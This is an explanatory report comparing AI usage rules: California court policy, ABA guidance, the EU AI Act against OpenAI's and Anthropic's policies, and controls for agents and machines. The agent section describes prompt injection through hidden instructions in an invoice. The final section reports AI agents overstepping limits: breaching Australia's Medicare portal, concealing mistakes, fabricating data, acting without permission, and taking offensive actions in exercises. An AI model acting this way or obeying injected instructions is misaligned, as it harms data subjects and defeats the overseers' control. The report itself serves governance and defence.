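Neither Rule 10.430 nor Santa Barbara's policy specifies a penalty. A court can presumably discipline a clerk who ignores its policy, as it could for any other breach of its rules. The consequences for a court that never adopted a policy are less clear.

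### Duties that lawyers already had

Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024 by the American Bar Association, the largest organisation of US lawyers, explains what lawyers' existing duties mean when they use generative AI, instead of adding new rules. The opinion is advisory, but the state rules that bind lawyers mostly follow the association's model rules.

Confidentiality illustrates the difference. A California clerk may not put confidential information into a public system. Under the opinion, a lawyer may put a client's information into a tool that learns from what users enter if the client gives informed consent, which requires more than a standard sentence in the engagement letter. The difference makes sense because a client can weigh the risk and say no, whereas the parents in a custody case never chose to have the clerk handle their file.

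The two have similar requirements on accuracy. Lawyers' duties of competence and of honesty towards courts require them to check AI output, and how much they must check depends on the tool and the task. The opinion goes further on disclosure in one respect, because it requires lawyers to tell clients about AI when the clients ask, or when its output will influence a significant decision in the case, even if a person rewrote every word.

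The opinion also covers overcharging, which a list of AI principles would probably miss because none of the usual principles concerns it. Lawyers who bill by the hour may charge only for the time they spend, so a lawyer who drafts a pleading in fifteen minutes with AI can bill for those minutes and the time spent checking it, but not for the hours saved. However, the opinion has no separate section on discrimination, which is the subject of one of California's six clauses. An organisation that writes its own policy would do well to try both methods, starting once from the duties its staff already have and once from the harms that AI could cause.

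### From a harm to a clause

California's task force started from risks, and its work suggests a general procedure with six steps. The federal rulings that the two judges withdrew show how it works:

1. **Name the harm.** A party loses because a ruling relies on a quotation that no court ever wrote.
2. **Find the activity that causes it.** Someone copies AI research into a draft ruling.
3. **Find who controls that activity.** The intern or law clerk who writes the draft can check it, and the judge can refuse to sign it.
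4. **Set the condition.** Before the judge signs, someone other than the drafter opens every cited case and finds the quotation.
5. **Choose the record.** The checker initials each citation on a list that stays with the draft.
6. **Appoint an owner.** The judge's senior clerk sends no ruling for filing without the list, and answers for it if one gets through.

Rule 10.430 covers the first four steps in general terms and leaves out the last two. The model policy makes AI output the responsibility of "the person who authorizes or uses it". These may be two different people, and each could blame the other.

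### A fairness clause for a hiring tool

Suppose a court buys a tool to rank 400 applications for clerks' jobs. The court's values statement promises "fairness", but that doesn't tell the recruiter what to do. The court has to name a more specific harm, such as that the tool could rank recent graduates above people over 40 who would do the job equally well.

This harm comes from rejecting everyone below a certain rank on the list. The recruiter can read applications, but the head of human resources chose the tool, its criteria and the cut-off, so the main duty should fall on him.

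He also needs a test for discrimination. Suppose 200 applicants are under 40 and 200 are 40 or older, and the tool shortlists 60 of the younger group (30 percent) and 36 of the older group (18 percent). The older group's rate is 0.6 times the younger group's. US employment regulators adopted a rule of thumb in 1978 that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination, so the tool fails. It would have needed to shortlist at least 48 older applicants to pass.

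The finished clause might read:

> Staff may use software to rank job applicants only if the head of human resources has approved it for that type of job. Before approving it, and after each round of hiring, he compares shortlisting rates by age, sex and race, where applicants have given this information. If any group's rate is below four-fifths of the highest, staff stop using the ranking until he has found and corrected the cause. A recruiter reads each application before rejecting it and records the reason. Job adverts state that the court uses AI to rank applications. The head of human resources keeps the rankings, comparisons and reasons for four years. These rules do not apply to checking whether an applicant holds a required licence.

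The clause covers all ranking software because Rule 10.430 applies only to systems that generate new content and may not cover a tool that only calculates a score. The four years match how long California employers have had to keep data from automated hiring decisions since October 2025.

With ten applicants, one person more or less on the shortlist can change the test result from a pass to a fail, so a small court should combine several rounds before drawing a conclusion. A tool can also pass the test and still treat people unfairly, for instance by ranking older women low and older men high. As with Utah's physicians, the recruiter's review would be a better check on the tool if she read the applications before seeing the ranking.

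The main drawback of reading every application is the time it takes. At three minutes each, 400 applications take 20 hours, and the court bought the tool largely to avoid that work. The court could let the recruiter read only a random sample of the low-ranked applications, which would save most of the time. But it would then reject some people whose applications nobody had read, and if the tool ran on Claude, this would probably breach Anthropic's review requirement.

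## The EU AI Act as a source of policy wording

California's task force decided against listing forbidden uses, but the European Union wrote two lists into its AI Act, which became law in 2024. Several bans in OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies closely resemble those in the first list, but the companies apply them to users everywhere and often prohibit more than the law does.

### Two lists and their dates

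Article 5 of the Act lists forbidden practices, such as scraping the internet for faces to build a recognition database. Annex III lists high-risk uses, which are legal if the companies involved meet certain requirements. The two lists roughly correspond to prohibited and restricted uses in a company's policy.

Annex III has eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the specific uses listed under each area count as high-risk, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission can add uses by delegated act, without a new law, so the list is less rigid than California's task force feared such lists would be.

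Human review has a different role in the Act than in the companies' policies. A deployer can meet most of Anthropic's requirements for high-risk advice and decisions through human review and disclosure. Under the Act, human oversight is one of many requirements, and the European Commission says that adding a reviewer does not by itself make a system low-risk. The provider can claim an exemption if the system performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, improves work that a person has already finished, or looks for patterns in past decisions. A system that profiles people never qualifies.

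The lists apply from different dates. The first eight bans in Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025. Annex III was due to follow on 2 August 2026, but amendments that entered into force six days earlier postponed it to 2 December 2027. One reason was that the technical standards companies need for compliance were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one had been published by then. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start in August 2028.

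The same amendments added a ban on AI systems that generate sexual or intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists this as the ninth prohibited practice, and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026. A company that sells an image generator for other purposes breaks the ban only if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and its safeguards are inadequate. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) includes "usage restrictions" among the possible safeguards, alongside refusal training and filters. But the safeguards must demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely, so a sentence in a usage policy would probably not be enough by itself.

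### Five bans in three versions

The table compares five of the original bans, using the text of Article 5 from the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. "Wider" means a company forbids more than the law does.

| Practice | Article 5 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial-recognition databases | Building or expanding them by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV | Wider: any such database without the subjects' consent | Wider: collecting biometric data without permission |
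| Real-time biometric identification | In public spaces for law enforcement, with three exceptions | Wider: by anyone, with no exceptions in the clause | Wider: tracking people by biometrics without consent, live or from recordings |
| Social scoring | Scores that lead to unjustified treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated context | Wider: any evaluation based on social behaviour or personal traits | Wider because no harm is needed, narrower because notice may be enough |
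| Emotion inference | At work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Nearly the same | Wider: in any setting, with the same exception |
| Crime prediction | Based solely on profiling or personality traits | Nearly the same | Wider for police, possibly narrower for others |

Suppose a gym photographs its members at the door and builds a face recognition database from the pictures without asking them. Article 5 doesn't prohibit the database, because the gym didn't scrape the pictures, though data protection law may. OpenAI's clause prohibits it because it requires the members' consent.

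The law's ban on real-time identification has three exceptions. Police may use the technology to look for an abducted child, to prevent an imminent threat such as a terrorist attack, or to find a suspect in certain serious crimes. A court or an independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. OpenAI's ban has none of these exceptions. It also covers a supermarket that scans its customers for known shoplifters, which this part of Article 5 does not.

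The companies differ most from the law on social scoring. Article 5 prohibits scoring people on their behaviour or characteristics only when the scoring covers a period of time and leads to bad treatment. OpenAI drops both conditions and prohibits evaluating or classifying people by their "social behavior, personal traits, or biometric data". Read literally, this prohibits a teacher from asking ChatGPT to summarise how well a pupil cooperates with others. OpenAI probably doesn't intend that, since its rules allow high-stakes uses in education with human review, but the teacher can't tell from the clause.

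Anthropic prohibits scoring people on their trustworthiness or social behaviour "without notification or their consent". This could mean that notice alone is enough. If so, a city that openly scored its residents and moved those with low scores down the housing list would comply with this clause but break the EU AI Act.

OpenAI's wording on emotion recognition follows the Act almost exactly. Anthropic's ban isn't limited to work and education, so it also covers a call centre using software to detect angry customers.

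The Act's ban on crime prediction exempts tools that help a person assess somebody's involvement in a crime from objective facts. OpenAI does not repeat the exemption, but the word "solely" in its ban has much the same effect. Anthropic bans predictive policing outright, as well as any suggestion about whom to investigate or arrest. A landlord who asks Claude to guess from an applicant's personality whether the applicant will commit a crime isn't doing police work, but Anthropic's ban on scoring might cover the request.

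These similarities don't prove that the companies copied the Act. The evidence that they did is strongest for OpenAI. Its change log records an update to "clarify prohibitions under applicable laws" on 29 January 2025, four days before Article 5 began to apply. An OpenAI help page, *Complying with the EU AI Act’s Prohibited Practices Requirements*, covers the Act's eight original prohibitions and tells customers not to use its services for those practices. OpenAI's list of sensitive areas also includes "product safety components", a term that is standard in the Act but unusual for a chatbot company. For Anthropic, the best evidence is its ban on sorting people by biometric data, which lists the same traits as Article 5, from race to sexual orientation, in the same order, though it leaves out the Act's exemption for labelling lawfully acquired datasets.

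### Why the stated purpose matters

The Act places most duties for a high-risk system on its provider, usually the company that developed it and sells it under its own name. Whether the system is high-risk depends on its "intended purpose", which the provider sets in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The European Commission would also look at usage policies. If these documents present a system as suitable for almost anything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as intended. It would not accept an exclusion in the terms of service if the company's marketing promotes the excluded use.

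DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, thinks the Commission's draft guidelines effectively create a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and points out that many providers advertise theirs for recruitment or legal research. The draft resembles OpenAI's 2022 argument that an exclusion shouldn't be enough by itself. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

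The draft creates a problem for restricted uses. Anthropic lets customers rank job candidates if they review the ranking and tell the candidates about it, and OpenAI lets its customers automate employment decisions with human review. A regulator could read either clause as evidence that hiring is an intended purpose. A company that banned all use in hiring would have a better defence, but careful employers would lose a useful tool. The law may therefore encourage companies to replace conditions with bans, at least on paper.

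Under Article 25, a deployer or another company can take over the provider's duties in three ways:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of another system, such as a general chatbot, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that system. Normally it must still give the new provider documentation, technical access and information about known failures. The amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) removes this duty if the original provider "clearly specified" that the system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. An exclusion in an acceptable-use policy could therefore save the company a lot of work, provided its other documents are consistent with it.

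Article 53 of the Act and its annexes also require providers of general-purpose models to document the acceptable-use policies that apply to their models, both for regulators and for companies that build on the models. These rules have applied since August 2025, with an exemption for some open-source models. They do not specify what a policy must prohibit, so a provider can comply by documenting a vague policy. But the requirement makes it harder for a provider to describe its policy differently to regulators and customers.

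### Ranking applicants with a general chatbot

Suppose a furniture company in Lyon receives 300 applications for five warehouse jobs. A recruiter uploads the CVs to a general-purpose chatbot and asks it for the best 20, planning to read those herself.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act doesn't prohibit using AI to rank job applicants, but Annex III covers it. The European Commission gives the example of a tool that produces scores or a list such as "top 5 candidates", and classifies it as high-risk even though recruiters can override it. A recruiter in Lyon who reads only the top-ranked applications and never looks at the other 280 has even less influence over the result. The exemption for preparatory tasks wouldn't apply to her tool, since its ranking largely decides who gets an interview.

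The provider's duties are harder to assign. If all the chatbot company's documents clearly exclude hiring, the furniture company has changed the system's purpose and becomes the provider. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) warns that a firm can take on these duties by using an off-the-shelf chatbot for a high-risk purpose or by building an agent to sift CVs. The furniture company would need a risk-management system, technical documentation and a conformity assessment for software it didn't build, and the chatbot company wouldn't have to help. Few furniture companies could manage this, so in practice the rule would stop most of them from using the chatbot for hiring.

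If the chatbot company instead advertises its product to recruiters, the system was probably high-risk from the start. The chatbot company is then the provider, and the furniture company is only a deployer. The furniture company must tell applicants about the AI and have someone competent oversee it, which is much easier than meeting a provider's obligations.

The recruiter does the same thing in both cases, and the applicants face the same risk. Treating the cases differently still makes some sense, because a company that makes money from a hiring tool should have to test it. But the furniture company needs to know which case it is in, and it may have to compare the usage policy with sales brochures to find out. Chatbot companies could solve this by stating in their usage policies whether they accept the provider's duties for each high-risk use they allow.

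None of these duties applies until December 2027. Until then, the furniture company must comply with existing discrimination and data protection law and with the developer's policy. If the chatbot runs on Claude, Anthropic's review and disclosure requirements already apply, and reading only the top 20 applications would probably breach them. If the company uses ChatGPT, OpenAI's policy requires a person to review high-stakes employment decisions. The recruiter could also breach its ban on evaluating "personal traits" if she asks which applicants seem most reliable.

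The company could avoid the high-risk rules by giving the chatbot smaller tasks. The Commission's draft exempts software that schedules interviews, checks a professional licence against an official register, or organises CVs in a database that recruiters can search. An applicant may also use a chatbot to tailor her CV to the job, because the employer doesn't control that use.

### One region's categories for everyone

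The Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) explains, but the Act doesn't require them to impose the same rules on customers outside the EU. OpenAI tells all its customers not to engage in the eight practices, although it says the duty to follow the Act applies to customers in the EU.

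A single policy is simpler for users and developers. A company with offices in Berlin and Chicago can train its staff once, and the developer doesn't have to work out where each user is. A single policy also protects people whose own governments have no such law. An employer in a country without a rule on emotion inference still can't use ChatGPT to check whether its staff are bored in meetings.

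However, people outside Europe had no vote on the Act, and they may reasonably disagree with it. Democracies differ, for example, on how far police may use face recognition. A company's version can also be stricter than the law it resembles. French police may search live camera footage for an abducted child if French law provides for it and a court approves, but OpenAI's clause forbids police everywhere from doing this unless the company grants an exception. The company then decides instead of a court, and it can change its policy without a vote. Exceptions for governments have already led to conflict, as in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance.

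The gain in consistency is also smaller than it looks, because the lists differ. The Act lists eight high-risk areas, Anthropic eleven and OpenAI twelve. Anthropic covers housing and medical advice, which are not areas of their own in Annex III, while the Act covers some uses that Anthropic's employment list doesn't mention, such as targeted job adverts on social media. A company that operates in Europe still has to read all three texts.

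Some company policies would be better if they borrowed more from the Act. For example, Anthropic's rule on shifts covers a café manager who lets Claude write next week's rota. The Commission's example of a high-risk scheduler ranks workers by punctuality, ratings and how often they turn down shifts. A system that only matches staff to the hours they are free would probably fall outside Annex III, and Anthropic could limit its rule in the same way.

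The objection to global rules is weak where a practice, such as building a face database from strangers' holiday photos, has little legitimate use. It is much stronger where the law allows a use under court supervision, which a usage policy can't provide. For those uses, a developer could keep its ban as the default and publish the conditions under which it would accept a local court's authorisation. Police in different countries would then know what they had to show, and the public could see which exceptions the company would make.

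## Rules for AI agents and machines

Most of the rules so far assume that a person reads an AI's output before anything happens. The recruiter in Lyon sees a ranking before she rejects anyone, and the nurse sees a draft before the patient does. An AI agent can act before anyone reads its output. If the furniture company connected its chatbot to its email account, the chatbot could rank the applicants and reject 280 of them before the recruiter had read any of their names. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore added rules for agents, and Singapore has published guidance for organisations that use them.

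### Why rules for answers fail for actions

Suppose a small building firm gives an agent access to its email, files and bank account, and the office manager asks it to pay the month's suppliers. A chatbot could only have listed the invoices. If it had misread £1,200 as £12,000, the manager might have noticed when she made the payment. An agent that misreads the invoice makes the payment itself, so the firm overpays by £10,800 before anyone sees the mistake. Because the agent can decide and act within the same second, nobody can review the payment first unless the firm has built in a pause.

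One instruction sets off many steps that nobody reviews. To pay ten suppliers, an agent might take 50 steps, from opening emails to typing in account numbers. If it gets each step right 99 percent of the time and its mistakes are independent, it has about a 60 percent chance (0.99^50) of making no mistakes. Early mistakes can also cause later ones. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives the example of an agent that invents an inventory figure and then orders too much or too little.

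Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. A manager may reasonably let an agent read staff files to answer questions about holidays, and also let it send email. With both permissions, the agent can email everyone's salary to a customer. A policy that approves tools one at a time does not prevent this. Such a policy is also of little use for agents that operate a whole computer, because they can do anything a person could do with a screen and a keyboard.

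In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will process, which can change what an agent does. An invoice might contain an instruction, in white letters on a white page, to send the firm's bank statements to a stranger. A chatbot that followed this instruction would write a strange summary, but an agent might send the statements. The attacker would never have accepted the developer's terms and would have no account for the developer to close.

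Some steps also can't be undone. The firm can correct a bad draft or move a meeting, but it can't take back an email that a customer has read, and it may not recover money paid to a fraudster.

The old rules already cover users who mean harm, since fraud is still fraud when an agent commits it, and Anthropic describes its guidance on agents as illustrations of its existing policy. But the office manager means no harm, and she can't learn from a list of forbidden purposes what access to give the agent or which steps to approve.

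### OpenAI's move from decisions to actions

OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (July 2025) applies to both ChatGPT agent and Operator, the company's earlier browser agent. Users must be at least 18. They may not use the agent for fake shopfronts or false reviews, or conceal the role of AI in an interaction. They also may not automate "stock trading or other investment transactions", or let the agent make decisions in sensitive domains, such as credit, housing and migration, "without human involvement".

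OpenAI's guidance allows automated loan decisions if a human is involved, but it includes no such exception for automated trading. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. One plausible reason is that trades take effect at once, so the money may be lost before a person notices a mistake. However, OpenAI introduces both rules with a ban on regulated activities "without following applicable laws and rules", so a licensed broker could argue that automated trading is allowed where it is legal.

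A copy of OpenAI's general policy saved in November 2025 prohibits "automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review". Since 20 November 2026, the clause has covered high-stakes "actions", including transactions and submissions.

This matters when an agent carries out a decision its user has already made. Suppose a woman asks an agent to renew her residence permit, and it submits the form with the wrong date of entry. Under the old wording, she could argue that the only decision was to apply, and that she had made it herself. The new wording clearly covers the submission, because submitting the form materially affects her rights and migration is on the list. She has to make sure a person reviews the form, but OpenAI doesn't require that person to be qualified, so she can review it herself.

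The clause doesn't specify when the review must happen. It is most sensibly read as requiring review before the form goes to the immigration office, since a later review would do her little good. How much a person has to look at is less clear. If a broker's agent submits 500 insurance claims and an employee reads the template and ten of the claims, OpenAI could treat that as human review of all 500 or of only ten.

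The two texts are also hard to reconcile on investments. The 2026 policy lists "financial activities and credit" among the sensitive areas, so it would let an agent buy shares if a person reviewed the purchase. The 2025 guidance tells users not to automate such purchases at all. A user could argue that a purchase she approves isn't automated, but she shouldn't have to. OpenAI could settle the matter by revising the 2025 guidance.

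### Anthropic's examples and the well-meaning user

Anthropic announced its separate guidance on agents in August 2025, after releasing Claude Code, a tool that writes and runs software, and a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. It cited the potential for "scaled abuse, malware creation, and cyber attacks" as its reason.

Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* gives examples under four headings:

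- **Surveillance and data collection:** tracking what people do online without notice or consent, or using facial recognition websites.
- **Harmful content:** building websites that mimic real ones, or impersonating someone without consent.
- **Scaled abuse:** spamming crisis helplines, manipulating online polls, or reporting people in bulk through abuse-reporting systems.
- **Unauthorised access:** installing backdoors, making unauthorised payments, or using a person's stored password to change their account without permission.

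The examples of scaled abuse are the most specific to agents. A single false abuse report is a nuisance, but an agent that files ten thousand of them could get somebody's account closed. Most of the other examples were already forbidden to people who used Claude only for advice.

Nearly all the examples describe users who intend harm. For everyone else, the important rule is the usage policy's statement that users are responsible for their agents, which contains no exception for accidents. Suppose the building firm's manager asks an agent to find cheap timber and, without being asked to, it opens five accounts with one merchant to claim a new-customer discount five times. The firm appears to have broken the policy, because Anthropic prohibits actions that circumvent other platforms' terms. Amazon and Perplexity have disputed how far such terms can bind an agent.

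Strict responsibility is defensible because the firm chose what the agent could access, gains from its work, and is usually the only one able to monitor it. An exception for accidents would also give dishonest users an easy excuse. But the firm didn't train the model and can't predict everything it will do. A reasonable compromise would keep the firm responsible but make the penalty depend on its precautions, such as whether it had limited the agent's access. Anthropic can already do this, because the policy lets it choose between a warning and a suspension, but it could say publicly that it does.

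Anthropic also requires consumer-facing agents that communicate with "external users" to disclose that they are AI, at least when a chat begins. This doesn't clearly cover an agent that emails the timber merchant, who isn't using the firm's product. Another clause forbids convincing people that they are dealing with a human when they aren't, which would probably cover an email in the manager's name that she had never read. OpenAI's 2025 ban on concealing the role of AI in "tasks or interactions" is simpler to apply here.

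### Machines that could injure someone

The 2026 version of Anthropic's policy has separate rules for machines. The rules apply when hardware acts on Claude's output without human approval and could do any of the six kinds of thing listed in the table. For each kind, the table also gives an invented example and a limit that would work even if Claude gave the wrong command.

| High-risk physical action | Example | A limit outside the model |
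|---|---|---|
| Moving through shared space | A cart carries bricks across a busy yard | The motor controller caps its speed |
| Applying force that could injure someone | A robot arm stacks paving slabs | Opening the gate to the arm cuts the power |
| Controlling hazardous energy or materials | A kiln fires tiles | A separate thermostat shuts off the gas |
| Acting on the human body | A pump delivers a painkiller | The pump refuses to exceed an hourly dose |
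| Controlling safety systems | A program locks and unlocks fire doors | The doors unlock whenever the alarm sounds |
| Running industrial processes | A dairy pasteurises milk | A valve diverts milk that isn't hot enough |

Anthropic requires three safeguards. A qualified person must be able to observe the machine and stop it at any time. The machine must stop or hold a safe state if that person intervenes or if it loses its connection to Anthropic's services. The machine, or a controller that doesn't depend on the model's output, must enforce any operating limits, such as those on speed, force or dose.

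A stop button is not enough to make the brick cart safe. If the supervisor takes two seconds to notice that the cart is heading for someone and press the button, the cart travels two metres before braking at one metre per second, but eight metres at four metres per second. With the braking distance added, the cart may reach the person before it stops at the higher speed. A low speed limit gives the supervisor time to act. If the limit were only an instruction to Claude, a misunderstanding or a prompt injection could remove it, but neither can change a limit enforced by a motor controller that the model cannot override.

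Stopping isn't always safe, which is presumably why Anthropic allows a machine to enter a safe state instead. A cart can halt, but a drone has to hover or land, and a patient could suffer if a pump suddenly cut off a drug. The deployer therefore has to work out in advance what "safe" means for each machine.

The policy doesn't say how many machines one person may supervise. Somebody with forty carts on a screen is "able to observe" all of them in a sense, but would probably notice a problem too late. Another weakness is that the rules apply only when hardware acts "without human approval". Under a literal reading, a worker with no training could approve each movement of a crane, and the firm would then need neither a qualified supervisor nor an independent limit. Anthropic seems not to have intended this, because a later exclusion exempts plans and commands only if a qualified person reviews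 them before the equipment runs. The firm should keep the limits either way, since they cost little once installed and still work when the worker is tired.

Medical devices can fall under two sets of rules. An insulin pump that adjusts a dose acts on the body, so the rules for machines apply, but adjusting a dose also counts as a high-risk medical recommendation. Applying both sets would require a clinician to approve an adjustment every few minutes, which would make an automatic pump pointless. Anthropic could fix this by stating that the rules for machines replace prior review once a clinician has set the permitted range.

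Anthropic exempts household devices that stay within the manufacturer's limits and can cause nothing worse than discomfort or inconvenience. A lamp qualifies, but an oven probably doesn't because it can start a fire. Anthropic also exempts software that only monitors equipment, and laboratory automation that handles non-hazardous materials inside enclosed instruments. None of this replaces the law on vehicles, aviation or workplace safety, and a separate ban covers weapons.

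### Singapore's framework for agents

Anthropic requires independent limits for a machine such as a brick cart, but not for a software agent with a bank account. Singapore's framework recommends them for software too. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, launched it in Davos on 22 January 2026, according to her ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

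Under the framework, organisations should assess and limit the risks before they deploy an agent, make people meaningfully accountable for it, use technical controls throughout its life, and give its users the information and training they need. The framework contains no list of prohibited uses and no penalties, so an organisation would have to write its own acceptable-use policy from it.

The most useful distinction for writing rules about agents is between an agent's "action-space" and its autonomy. The action-space is everything its tools and permissions let it do, and autonomy is how freely it can choose its own steps. An agent that can investigate a software fault in any way it likes, but can only read files, has high autonomy and a fairly small action-space. An agent that can change files and browse the web, but needs approval at each step, has low autonomy and a larger action-space.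 A policy that regulates "autonomous agents" would cover only the first, although the second could do more damage if its supervisor stopped paying attention.

IMDA advises giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires, preferably for a limited time. The agent should also have its own identity, tied to a person or department, so that anyone reading the log can tell whether a manager or her agent sent an email. As a rule of thumb, nobody should be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

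IMDA also prefers controls that work whether or not the model follows instructions. If an agent shouldn't use a tool, the organisation should block the tool instead of telling the agent not to use it. One of the framework's case studies applies this to payroll at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong. The head of human resources sets a ceiling for each month's transfer, and secure hardware checks every step against it. The agent never receives salaries or bank details, so an attacker can't trick it into revealing them.

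These case studies show that such controls are practical, but they are weaker evidence that the controls work. Companies supplied the case studies, often about their own products, and those for Terminal 3 and the IT firm Dayos don't report how often the agents made mistakes or how many of those mistakes the controls caught.

### Sorting an office agent's actions

Before Dayos let an agent handle internal IT requests, it scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo the mistake, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Other organisations could copy this method. The agent handles 60 percent of requests, such as password resets, by itself, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30 percent, the agent finds the likely cause and proposes a solution, which an engineer must approve. It doesn't handle the remaining 10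 percent, which include security changes.

The building firm can sort its own agent's actions by whether the firm can undo them, whom they reach, and whether the employee who asked for them has the authority to do them alone.

| Action | Can the firm undo it? | Whom does it reach? | Who has the authority? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read project files and the shared inbox | Nothing to undo | Nobody outside the firm | All office staff | Allowed |
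| Draft an email or a payment | Yes | Nobody yet | All office staff | Allowed |
| Send an email outside the firm | No | Customers, suppliers, strangers | All office staff | Approval needed |
| Pay a supplier | Rarely | The supplier and the firm's bank balance | The manager, up to £5,000 a month per supplier; otherwise the owner | Approval needed |
| Delete a file | Yes, for thirty days | Anyone who needs the file | All office staff | Approval needed; permanent deletion forbidden |
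| Change who can access a system | Yes, but perhaps too late | Everyone whose data is in it | The owner | Forbidden |

Agents are forbidden to change permissions, even with approval, because doing so could undo every other rule in the table. An agent that can widen its own access to the bank account can make payments without the manager's approval. The owner can change permissions by hand, which might take a few minutes a month in a small firm.

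The £5,000 limit applies to each supplier's monthly total because an agent, or a fraudster directing it, could otherwise split a £12,000 payment into three of £4,000.

Verbs such as "read" and "send" are too coarse on their own, however. An agent can harmlessly read project files, but not staff files, which most of the office has no authority to open. It can remind a colleague about a meeting without approval, but needs approval for a message that cuts his hours. Anthropic lists changing shifts or pay as high-risk, and OpenAI's rule on high-stakes actions also covers employment. The firm therefore has to consider what a message does as well as who receives it.

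Dayos's sorting of requests has a similar difficulty. It lists "access requests" among those the agent handles alone and "permission modifications" among those it may not touch, yet granting access can require changing permissions. Dayos also describes every automated action as reversible, but if the agent resets a password for an impostor, reversing the reset doesn't undo the disclosure of what the impostor has already read.

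The firm's rule might read:

> The office agent may read project files and the shared inbox, prepare drafts, and send colleagues messages that do not affect their pay, hours or employment. Before it sends a message outside the firm, pays a supplier or moves a file to the bin, someone authorised to take that step alone must approve it. The approver sees the recipient, the amount and any attachments. If no approver is available, the agent waits. The bank blocks payments to accounts that the owner has not registered. The agent has no access to staff files and cannot permanently delete files or change permissions.

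Suppose a fraudster copies a real supplier's invoice for £4,800 and adds hidden instructions for the agent to pay a new account. The agent drafts the payment, and the manager approves it because the supplier's name is familiar and the amount looks right. The bank refuses the payment because the owner never registered the account. The fraudster's best remaining option is to persuade the owner to register it, so before registering any new account, the owner should phone the supplier on a number the firm already has.

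### Approval fatigue

Requiring approval for fewer steps can improve oversight. Suppose an agent takes 400 steps a day and its manager insists on approving all of them. At 20 seconds each, she would spend more than two hours a day clicking, and she would soon stop reading the requests. If only 40 steps need approval, she can give each one a full minute and finish in 40 minutes.

IMDA warns about alert fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has worked well before. The trial of doctors in Pakistan suggests that expertise doesn't fully protect reviewers from a machine's mistakes. IMDA's framework recommends short requests that state the risk clearly, and a written justification for the riskiest steps. Tencent's coding assistant, CodeBuddy, partly matches this advice. It reads files without asking, requires approval to edit them, and explains complex commands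 in plain language so that users know what they are approving.

Tencent's CodeBuddy also lets users approve some commands permanently for a project. This greatly reduces approval requests, but it is risky because a command that resembles a safe one may do something extra. CodeBuddy asks again when a command looks suspicious, which helps only if it recognises the danger. Approving a plan once, instead of each step, is also risky because the agent may read a malicious document halfway through. Both shortcuts are much safer when a fixed limit, like the bank's list of accounts, stays in place.

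An organisation also needs to check whether its approvers are paying attention. IMDA suggests tracking how long they take and how often they reject or change what the agent proposes. If the manager rejects only one request in 200, she may be rubber-stamping, or the agent may be good. The owner could find out which by planting, over a month, ten faulty payment requests that the bank would block anyway. If she catches nine, she is paying attention and the low rejection rate is not a concern. If she catches three, the firm needs fewer requests, better ones or a different approver.

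IMDA recommends denying an action by default when nobody answers a request for approval. A supplier may then go unpaid because the manager is ill, but the firm can apologise for the late payment and name a deputy. Allowing the action after an hour's silence would be much worse, because an attacker would only have to wait until the weekend.

### When the developer's own agent breaks in

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered the Medicare Statistics Portal, which holds data from Australia's public health insurance system. The agent was working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it accessed both public and non-public files. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems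 may also have been compromised.

The public learned of the breach only in September. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese blamed OpenAI for the delay. But the company may not have caused all of it. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts showing delays within the Australian government too.

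OpenAI's agents also took over a German wiki, reportedly making more than 15,000 edits. In mid-September the company published six more cases, all from training or evaluation, in which models had tried to conceal mistakes, fabricate data or act without permission, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. A month later OpenAI disclosed another four, which involved financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

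Anthropic has also reported incidents in which Claude took offensive actions while trying to solve cybersecurity exercises. When the company edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 still took such actions. Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned but narrow in scope, because the models kept to their exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and never concealed evidence. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out an attack. That may be true of Claude, but OpenAI's agent was working on a health research task when it entered the Medicare portal.

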